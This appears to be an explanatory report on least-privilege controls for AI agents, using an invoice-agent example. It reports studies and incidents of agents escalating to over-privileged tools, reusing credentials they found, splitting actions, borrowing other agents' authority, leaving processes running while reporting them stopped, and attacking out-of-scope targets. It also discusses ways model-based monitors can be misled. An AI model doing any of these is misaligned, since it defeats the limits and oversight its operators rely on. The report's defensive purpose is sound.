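When a server refuses a request, ordinary software usually reports an error or sends the request again. An agent can also look for another way to do the job. If the accounting server's correction form is down for maintenance, the invoice agent could try again later or tell the manager. If its access allows it, the agent could also write the correction directly to the ledger's database, where nothing checks the $500 limit.

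### Choosing a more powerful tool after an error

Models differ widely in how often they choose tools with more privileges than a task needs. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated tasks. Each task comes with six tools, any of which can complete it. Three have limited privileges, and the other three have excess privileges, such as administrator access or the ability to skip an approval step. The limited tools at first return temporary errors unrelated to permissions, and the agent has five turns to finish.

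Yang and colleagues counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before it had tried all three limited ones. Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of tasks. The small open model Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

Errors made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 made an over-privileged choice in 53 tasks, and in 48 of them the choice came after an error. It had first tried one limited tool in 13 of those tasks and two in the other 35. In the remaining 5 tasks, it chose a powerful tool immediately.

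One group of tasks included tools that make a lasting change where a temporary one would do. The rate of over-privileged choices ranged from 6.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 52.7% for MiniMax-M2.7. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 (16.5%), two of the most careful models overall, had their highest rates in this group out of the five risk groups. A lasting change can undermine a time limit, though it doesn't always give the agent lasting access. If the invoice agent sets up a permanent data feed to read one month's invoices, the feed may keep running after the agent's token expires.

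Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce its over-privileged choices. After such training, Qwen2.5-7B's score for harmful behavior fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training that rewarded the use of limited tools worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%.

### Telling the agent how powerful each tool is

A company could also tell the agent which tools are powerful. For *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues ran the same 544 tasks on eight models in October, for a total of 27,456 runs. In some runs, each tool's description ended with a label such as "administer, cost 9/10". In others, the model received an instruction to use the minimum necessary permissions and, after an error, to retry at the same level first.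 The biggest improvement in completing tasks safely was on Qwen3.5-397B:

| What the model received | Used a powerful tool before trying all the limited ones | Used a powerful tool at any point | Finished without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

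The labels cut early use of powerful tools by 19.3 percentage points, the largest drop among the eight models, but the model usually used a powerful tool later. In one run with labels only, it tried each limited tool once, got three errors, and then used a powerful tool, although any of the limited tools would have worked on a second try. When it also had the instruction, it retried the first tool and finished the task.

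Parkinson and colleagues also ran three small models on tasks without errors. One of them, Qwen3-8B, used a powerful tool in 8.1% of these tasks, whereas with errors it used one too early in 56.6%. A server could therefore reduce needless escalation by reporting that a failure is temporary and when the agent can try again.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used powerful tools, but it completed only 19.9% of the tasks without the extra instruction. It usually tried each limited tool once, then stopped and reported the failure. This behavior would suit a manager who is available to help, but would be less useful for an overnight job. The instruction raised its completion rate to 32.0%.

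Labels and instructions are easy to add, but the model can ignore them. Qwen3.5-397B still used a powerful tool in 39.3% of tasks when it had both. If the company already knows that the limited tools are enough, it can withhold the powerful ones.

### Following limits written in plain language

Agents often receive limits in a *skill*, a document that describes how to do a type of task and what the agent may do. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, choose suitable skills and then stay within their limits.

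In the first test, the models had to pick the least powerful skill that would fulfill each of 600 requests. They failed 35.5% to 52.7% of the time. The failure rate was 3.3% to 16.7% when a request made the necessary authority fairly clear, but at least 75.3% when its wording suggested a broader task.

In the second test, the models received a skill's full text, including its limits, and chose tools for 1,543 requests. They failed 45.2% to 66.6% of the time. When a broader tool was more convenient, for example because it needed fewer details, the failure rate rose to 75.0% to 97.8%. Li and colleagues conclude that models treat written limits as advice.

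These rates include more than dangerous choices. GPT-5.4's 66.6% failure rate in the second test includes 22.8 percentage points for missing or unreadable answers. The test also counts any tool outside the reference set as over-privileged, even if it is merely unnecessary.

Some tasks may have several correct answers. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* found no single least-privileged answer for 29.8% to 33.3% of the tasks it examined on Microsoft Graph, Microsoft's interface to its business services. The figure for Google's services was 3.2%. The answers always authorized different operations, so a test that accepts only one could wrongly fail a model that chose another.

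*Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) introduced AuthBench, a benchmark that tests whether models can work out the limits for themselves. As Parkinson and colleagues describe it, a model has to write the smallest set of permissions for a task, and is always told to follow least privilege. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) stresses that this happens before the agent starts the task. AuthBench therefore tests a skill closer to drafting a Progent policy than to choosing a tool after an error.

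Working out the limits is difficult because people rarely list everything an agent shouldn't touch. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example that involves no attacker. A user asks an agent to tidy up a folder that contains project files, two pieces of trash and an old backup of credentials. The agent should delete only the trash, but the request doesn't mention the backup, so the agent has to infer that the backup is off-limits.

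### Agents under limits that are actually enforced

In the tool-choice tests by Yang, Parkinson, Li and their colleagues, every tool was already available to the model, so the tests don't show what an agent does when a system denies it permission. The settings were also simulated, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models. Two other studies did enforce limits.

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 89 command-line tasks. Under the strictest policy, the operating system let agents write to only a few folders and denied them administrator rights, and a proxy let them reach only approved internet domains. The same limits applied to any program an agent started. Nobody told the agents about the policy, so they encountered each limit as an error.

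The policy made seven tasks impossible. On the other 82, the average success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%, but the agents almost never gave up early:

| How the run ended | No restrictions | Strictest policy |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.7% |

Some agents kept trying after they were blocked. Runs that hit the network limit averaged 10.5 blocked attempts, compared with 1.4 for runs that hit a limit on administrator rights.

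Davidovich and colleagues also read 200 logs from two tasks on which the strictest policy roughly tripled the typical cost. Almost all of the extra cost came from agents building substitutes for what they couldn't reach, for example by compiling software from source code or using different data.

These substitutes stayed within the policy, and a company may often welcome them. If the invoice agent can't open a contract, it might work out the price from purchase orders. But it might also find a copy of the contract in a shared mailbox it can read. The email server would allow this because the agent has access to the mailbox, even though the legal department meant to keep the contract private.

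Workarounds can also use up the compute budget. Under the strictest policy, the average cost rose to 2.59 times its unrestricted level for the 32 tasks whose standard solution no longer worked, and to 1.14 times for the other 50. At the higher ratio, an invoice job that normally costs $20 in model calls would need about $52 and hit its $40 cap before finishing.

The study measured how much the limits reduced performance, but not how well they prevented escape. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) looked more directly at attempts to cross a boundary. It tested Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, Codex CLI with GPT-6.1 Sol, and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model, all with their usual permission prompts turned off.

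Dhuri put a *gate*, a simple filter with no language model, between the agents and a simulated service to block and record forbidden requests. In one set of tasks, the approved address refused the agent's request, but the documentation also listed an old address marked "do not use". In another, the agent's token didn't work, and a more powerful one was in a file the task didn't require. A third set contained planted instructions to send a token elsewhere.

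The agents attempted a forbidden request in 5 of 90 runs behind the gate. All five runs used OpenCode with DeepSeek, and the gate blocked all 11 forbidden requests. In a separate set of 45 runs without the gate, forbidden requests reached the service in 7, though the service itself refused 3 of them. The experiment was small and had only one author. Because of an error in the run script, Dhuri couldn't compare the same instructions with and without the gate.

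Dhuri also tested a page of written rules, but three attempts without it and two with it were too few to show whether it made a difference. The page had an unexpected effect on ordinary coding tasks. Codex CLI applied one of the rules more broadly than the other agents did, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The scores of the other three agents in that part of the study changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. The gate treated every agent's requests alike, but the effect of a written rule depends on how a particular model interprets it.

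### Agents that exceeded their authorized scope in 2026

OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes a July incident in which OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI moved to contain the agents and later paused part of its training for two weeks.

In simulations run by the UK AI Security Institute, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in some runs without being asked, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The institute tested this version with OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards turned off. OpenAI says the public version refuses advanced requests of this kind.

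In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope.

The first two cases show that capable agents can go beyond what someone authorized. Both involved tests of hacking ability, so a company can't use them to estimate how often an agent reconciling invoices would do anything similar.

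### Five kinds of workaround

An agent can get around a limit without breaking the system that enforces it. Different workarounds need different controls, and the evidence for some is much stronger than for others.

| Limit it escapes | Workaround | Main control | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope of a credential | Using other authority within reach | Keep spare credentials away from the agent | Observed in tests and in real use |
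| Cap on each action | Splitting an action into smaller ones | Cap the combined total | Argued |
| Limits on one agent | Acting through another agent or account | Give each agent its own authority, but share one total | Helpers inheriting permissions observed; borrowing authority to escape a limit argued |
| Expiry or revocation | Leaving work that continues afterwards | Check permission again when the work runs | Lasting changes observed; making them to escape expiry argued |
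| The mandate itself | Persuading a person to grant more | Check the request against independent evidence | Requests observed; misleading ones argued |

The PocketOS agent used a token from an unrelated file, and Dhuri observed similar behavior. In all five relevant runs without written rules, OpenCode sent the service an access token it had found in the project. The gate didn't prevent this because it checked each request's destination but not whether the token belonged to the task. With the rules, no such token reached the service, though five runs are too few to establish that the rules caused the change.

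*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends that a separate service issue a short-lived credential for each operation, so that agents don't hold long-lived secrets. Companies also have to remove old credentials from the places their agents can search.

An agent could get around the $500 limit on corrections by splitting a $900 correction to an invoice into two of $450. A cumulative limit of $500 per invoice would block the second. It would also stop an honest agent from correcting two separate $300 errors on the same invoice, so the manager needs a way to approve exceptions. Surapani and colleagues recommend that evaluations of least-privilege systems measure such false refusals as well as the attacks the systems prevent. None of the experiments in this section tested whether agents deliberately split actions.

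An agent might also hand work to a helper. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI and found that helper agents inherit their parent's permissions. The helper gains no permissions its parent lacks, but it may receive far more than its task requires. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) adds that a single policy for a whole task can't give two agents different authority, and proposes giving each agent its own capabilities.

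A more serious problem arises if the other agent already has more authority. Suppose the invoice agent can't post a $900 correction, but the finance director's agent can. If the director's agent carries out the invoice agent's request, it becomes a confused deputy. The accounting server must be able to identify who originally made the request, and should refuse it if it exceeds the invoice agent's mandate. None of the studies above tested whether an agent would use another agent's authority in this way.

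Work can continue after an agent's access ends, even if the agent didn't intend it to. *Ring-0 by Default* found that a command-line agent could report a task as stopped while the underlying process kept running. The company should stop processes from outside the agent and confirm they have ended. Scheduled work should also check the mandate each time it runs. If the invoice agent creates a nightly export on 20 October, the export should fail on 1 November because the mandate has ended, even if it has its own credential.

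The company usually wants a blocked agent to ask a person for more access. In Dhuri's tasks with a destructive shortcut, the agents asked for confirmation in 19 of the 30 runs behind the gate. But an agent might give a misleading reason for its request, which Dhuri didn't test. The manager can check the agent's explanation against the accounting server's records, though people may approve requests without looking. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), one vendor found that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts.

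### When enforcement outside the model works

The strongest argument for enforced limits is that they don't depend on the model's aims or judgment, both of which someone else may influence. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) planted malicious instructions, and agents misused tools they already had in an average of 84.80% of cases. A server that rejects every correction above $500 will reject one for $600 whether the agent is mistaken, manipulated or determined to cheat.

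That guarantee covers only requests that reach the server's check. *Ring-0 by Default* found that the command-line agents checked access inside individual tools, so an action blocked in one tool could succeed through another. Davidovich and colleagues' limits covered more routes, because the operating system applied them to every program the agent started. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* recommends checking the whole environment, including network access, tokens for remote services and changes between approval and execution. It notes that separation designs and runtime checks remain untested in software repositories, where ordinary documentation often contains real commands.

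Limits that cover an agent's whole machine can still leave spare credentials within its reach. In the tests by Davidovich and colleagues, the strictest policy restricted where agents could write but not what they could read, so an agent could have read any credential stored in an accessible file. If that credential worked at an approved internet address, the network limit wouldn't have stopped the agent from using it there.

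Dhuri's test software accidentally left API keys for OpenAI, Google, Groq and DeepSeek where every agent could read them. One run printed all four, but no agent used another vendor's key. Each agent could reach only its own vendor's API and the simulated service, which limited what it could have done with the other keys.

The checker also has to work. An ordinary program can reliably compare an amount with $500, but many companies want a language model to judge less precise questions, such as whether an action fits the task. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* reports that Anthropic's automated permission checker missed 17% of 52 actions selected as examples of overeager behavior. *Ring-0 by Default* reports that a model-based monitor received text that the agent controlled. A misleading explanation could therefore influence the monitor's decision.

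Persistent agents make such errors more important. Suppose a checker misses each unacceptable request with probability 0.17, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of ten requests gets through is

1 − 0.83¹⁰ ≈ 84%

Real requests aren't independent, and a checker may give the same answer each time it sees the same one, but an agent can change its wording or plan after every refusal. A fixed rule is no more likely to allow a $600 correction on the tenth request than on the first. Its weakness is that somebody has to write the boundary in advance. Dhuri's gate used a list of forbidden requests, and Dhuri acknowledges that this approach can't protect boundaries a team can't list.

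A company can test its limits before the job starts, as Davidovich and colleagues did before every run. Their software tried forbidden actions, including attempts to bypass the restrictions, and confirmed that permitted actions worked. If a required check failed, the agent didn't start. For the invoice job, the company could try a $501 correction on a copy of the ledger, using the agent's own credentials and going through every available tool. Every attempt should fail, and a $499 correction through the normal form should succeed. The company could then search everything the agent can read for other credentials and remove them before giving it access to the real ledger.

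## How the people in charge loosen the limits

Suppose the invoice agent's card has reached its spending cap on 30 October and 12 invoices are still open. The manager can finish the job by hand, or she can log in to the card account and raise the cap, which takes about a minute.

She has a reason to raise the cap, because the refusal takes up her time now, whereas the harm the cap prevents is uncertain and would come later. Say the delay would cost the company $50, and there is a 1% chance that the agent will waste whatever she adds. If she adds $60, the expected loss is 60 cents, so she is right to do it. If she adds $6,000, the expected loss is $60, and she would do better to accept the delay. But the larger increase takes no more effort and saves her from having to come back next week, and if nothing goes wrong, she will never find out how much she risked.

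### Granting too much at the start

The easiest way to avoid later requests is to grant far more than the task needs. Researchers have measured such excessive grants on Ethereum, a blockchain that runs smart contracts, using data that predates today's AI agents.

To let an application spend digital tokens from their account, Ethereum users first send an *approval*, which names the application and the maximum it may spend. Users pay a fee for each approval. To avoid paying it again, they can send an *unlimited approval*, which sets the maximum so high that the application never reaches it.

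Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Penny Wise and Pound Foolish*, found 25.4 million approvals up to 31 July 2021, and 15.2 million of them (60%) were unlimited. They counted an approval as unlimited only if it covered a token's whole supply or the largest number the system can store. Another 23% didn't meet that definition but were still very large. Only 1.8% of approvals set the amount to zero, which is how a user revokes permission.

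At any moment, the application can take

min(amount approved, balance in the account)

Suppose a user with $5,000 in her account wants to pay an application $30. If she approves $30, the application can take nothing more once she has paid. If she gives an unlimited approval, it can still take the remaining $4,970 and anything she deposits later. In 2020, an application called UniCat stole more than $140,000 from its users through such approvals, which let it take even tokens they had never deposited with it. Users can also lose money through an honest application. In February 2021, a hacker stole more than $15 million from users who had approved an application called Furucombo to spend their funds.

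All 22 applications that Wang and colleagues examined requested unlimited access by default, and only 5 of the 31 applications and wallets let users change the amount, so the 60% figure doesn't show that most users wanted to give unlimited access. The figures are also five years old and concern ordinary software. But the agent's developers face a similar choice when they decide which permissions to request. A broad request spares the manager later interruptions, and she may have no easy way to narrow it.

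### Approving without reading

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for approval before it runs a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97% by August. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands are harmless. If 97% of the commands were safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them.

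Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. They were working in a test environment, where a mistake couldn't harm their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to replace most of these prompts with an automated check.

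Many users turn off some or all permission prompts. By June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Many of these rules let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which in practice lets it do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and gave the agent more autonomy as they gained experience.

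Since 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans have used the automated check by default. A language model reviews the riskier actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. It blocked 89% of the commands from the experiment. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 2.4% of those with the automated check contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. Another model graded the sessions, and users had chosen their own settings, so the check may not account for the whole difference.

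The check is better than a person who clicks "approve" without reading, but it still has to determine what the user meant to allow. Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that an earlier version had let through and found that the model had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up" proposed code changes doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

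### Keys that never expire

A company can also lose a limit by choosing the credential that is easiest to set up. Suppose the document archive doesn't support OAuth. The manager creates an API key, a fixed password for programs, and pastes it into the agent's settings. The job ends on 31 October, but the key keeps working until somebody deletes it.

The most recent separate figure for such keys comes from Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. In May, this team from Fudan University and Central South University reported on 7,973 servers that give agents tools over the internet:

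| How the server checks who is calling | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Of the 4,740 servers that checked credentials, 48.8% relied on static ones. The sample came from search engines that scan the internet, so it leaves out private company servers. Many of the servers that did not check credentials were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer records.

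An earlier study for the security vendor Astrix, *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), found that 53% of more than 5,200 open-source servers relied on long-lived static secrets and 8.5% used OAuth. The drop from 53% to 29% doesn't establish a trend, because Skverer's team analyzed published code while Zhou and colleagues contacted running servers. In August 2026, *Exposed by Design* reported that 380 of 414 running servers lacked OAuth. Some of the static tokens it describes were empty or easy to guess.

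Laziness is only part of the reason. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) points out that many tools need API keys because the services behind them don't support OAuth, so the manager has to choose between a permanent key and no access. Switching to OAuth can still leave security flaws and overly broad access. Zhou and colleagues found at least one security flaw in each of the 119 OAuth servers they could test fully, and NIST warns that modern authorization systems don't automatically prevent overly broad access.

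### Lending the agent a login

An agent given a manager's password gets all of the manager's access rights. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* lists people oversharing their credentials with agents among the problems NIST has observed in practice.

With the manager's online banking login, the invoice agent could pay any supplier up to the bank's limit for her, and the $200 cap on its own card would not restrict those payments. A bank that wants to block such agents would have difficulty recognizing one that uses her browser and password. The bank could instead require her to confirm each new payee on her phone, but this protects the company only if she reads the request.

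A bank that blocks every automated session will also stop agents that customers have good reason to use. Those customers need another way to delegate, such as a bank mandate with its own spending caps. Otherwise they may look for an agent that is harder to detect.

The method of payment may also affect who bears the loss. At the conference that Biometric Update covered, the payments lawyer Judie Rinearson said that credit card regulations currently provide the legal protection against fraudulent online purchases by agents. A company that gives an agent its bank login can't assume the same rules will cover a transfer.

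### Raising the cap again and again

Suppose the agent has spent its $40 budget for model calls and finished 1,150 of the 1,200 invoices. It estimates that another $5 will cover the rest. The manager should probably approve it, because the $40 is spent whatever she decides and $5 is a low price for 50 invoices.

But the estimate may well be too low, judging by the models' results in the tests by Lin and colleagues. The manager may face the same decision again a few days later, with even less work apparently left. If she raises the cap by half each time, it goes from $40 to $60, $90, $135 and $202.50. None of these increases looks unreasonable next to the previous cap, but after four of them the budget is just over five times what she first approved.

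$40 may have been the wrong limit, since she chose it before anyone knew how difficult the invoices were, and $202.50 may still be cheaper than an accountant. But she needs to make a decision about the whole job. She could set a maximum for all increases together at the start, say $60. Once the increases reached that total, she would have to compare the full cost of the job with its value, and not just the next $5 with the next few invoices.

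### Which remedies bind the manager

Some remedies only make a limit slower or less convenient to change. Others take the decision away from the manager, at least in part.

| Remedy | What she must do to loosen the limit | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Increases that expire | Approve them again | Nobody, but it slows her down |
| A request that shows the exact change | Read it and agree | Nobody |
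| One approval for a group of actions | Approve the plan | Nobody |
| A second approver | Persuade the finance director | The manager |
| A setting controlled by her employer | Persuade the administrator | The manager |
| A limit held by a bank or provider | Persuade the other firm | The manager and the company |
| A legal requirement | Get an exemption, or break the law | The manager, the company and usually the provider |

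**Increases can be set to expire.** If the manager raises the card's cap to $260 for one day, it returns to $200 afterward even if she forgets about it. The Ethereum figures suggest why this is useful, since so few approvals there revoked a permission. As with any renewal, she has to act to extend the increase, but she can do so without reconsidering it.

A request to loosen a limit should show the exact change, because the manager can't judge a request that misstates what she is granting. Wang and colleagues found two Ethereum applications, Curve and Yearn, whose own screens suggested that the user was approving the amount being spent, such as 10 tokens, while the software prepared an unlimited approval. A good request would read "Raise the card's total from $200 to $260 until midnight". Accuracy isn't enough, however. In Anthropic's experiment, the screen showed the dangerous command, and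 86.4% of the testers approved it.

**Grouping approvals.** People may consider requests more carefully if they have fewer, larger decisions to make. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the difference can't be attributed to closer attention alone. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese article on NIST's work, describes a similar idea in which a person approves a "flight plan" in advance and the system keeps the agent within it. The invoice agent could present one list of the six documents it wants to buy, with prices and reasons, instead of making six separate requests.

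Fewer prompts would have limited benefit, because Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. People can also miss a bad action when it is grouped with others, so the enforcement point should check each purchase against the approved list.

**A second approver.** How much it helps to require the finance director's consent as well depends on how carefully she and the manager read. Suppose each catches a bad request 13.6% of the time, like the testers, and independently of the other. The chance that at least one of them catches it is

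1 − 0.864² ≈ 25%

Two approvers catch nearly twice as many bad requests as one, but three out of four still get through. They could catch fewer in practice, because each may rely on the other to check.

An employer's administrators can turn off Claude Code's automated check for the whole organization, or add rules that block certain actions even if an employee asks for them. These rules restrict the agent more than the employee. Anthropic says a user who wants to do something the check never approves, such as sending secrets outside the company, can switch to another mode or run the command herself. To prevent this, the company also has to restrict which modes she can choose and what her own account can do.

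A provider's defaults can protect customers who never think about security. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) found that no server on the hosting platform Smithery allowed access without authentication, while 35% of those hosted elsewhere did, though that was only seven servers. Smithery puts an OAuth check in front of every server it hosts, so its customers don't have to set one up.

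A provider that earns more when its customer spends more has little reason to refuse an increase in the customer's spending cap, so the cap is a weaker safeguard than it looks. The customer can also open an account with a competing provider. A bank that would have to absorb the customer's unpaid debts has more reason to refuse an increase.

### What official guidance asks for

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a NIST project on applying existing identity standards to agents. It consists mostly of questions, including how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict when deploying it, and how to issue and revoke its keys.

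NIST followed this with a blog post in August. As quoted in Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI*, the post criticizes credential sharing, static tokens, overly broad access and "overusing Human-in-the-Loop approvals". It therefore treats asking for approval too often as a security problem in itself. In September, NIST (2026) finalized its guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse.

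The most specific advice on agents came on 27 October, when Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, published ten principles with three co-authors. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they call for:

- an identity for each agent, distinct from its user's and traceable to whoever launched it
- access that is minimal, temporary and revocable
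- human involvement when the stakes rise
- a separation between what the agent may do and what it decides to try
- a record of its actions that it can't alter

These principles apply to consumers as well as companies. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten, and it plans demonstrations and a practice guide with worked examples.

Other governments give similar advice. In May, six cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) published joint guidance on agents. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, the guidance describes least privilege as critical. Enterprise Security Tech reports that the guidance also recommends a distinct identity and tightly scoped privileges for every agent.

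None of these documents is binding on the company in the invoice example. The February paper seeks comments and leaves each organization responsible for assessing its own risks. The later principles and the joint guidance are recommendations. They could become binding if a regulator, an insurer or a large customer required compliance. Until then, a manager who ignores them breaks no rule unless her own company has adopted them.

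### When loosening is the right decision

A principal has to be able to change a mandate. The manager set her limits before she knew that a supplier had lost its delivery notes or that one invoice depended on a contract in the legal department. If nobody could raise the cap, one set too low on 15 October would still restrict the agent on 30 October. The company would also have less reason to start with a tight limit, since it couldn't correct one that proved too low.

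People may also remove limits entirely when the limits get in the way of ordinary work. According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted the automated check because its engineers were tiring of prompts and moving toward skipping permission checks. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, whose company considered skipping permission checks too dangerous to allow. He began building his own system, which sent sensitive actions to a person, but dropped it when Anthropic released the automated check. He still reviews each action himself when the work affects other teams. Both stories come from a vendor promoting its product, but they fit the usage figures.

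A looser limit can prevent more harm than a strict one if fewer people turn it off. Suppose a strict limit stops 95% of harmful actions while it is on, but half the staff turn it off. If harmful actions are spread evenly among the staff, it stops 47.5% of them overall. A looser limit that stops 80% while it is on, but is turned off by only a tenth of the staff, stops 72% overall. These numbers are invented, but a company can find the real ones by recording how often people turn a limit off and how often it refuses an action.

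The best way to keep people from removing a limit is to make small, justified increases easy. The card account could let the manager immediately add up to $100 without approval, once per job. Anything beyond that would need the finance director's approval. On 30 October, she could have bought two more documents within a minute, but she couldn't have raised the cap to $6,000 just to avoid being asked again.
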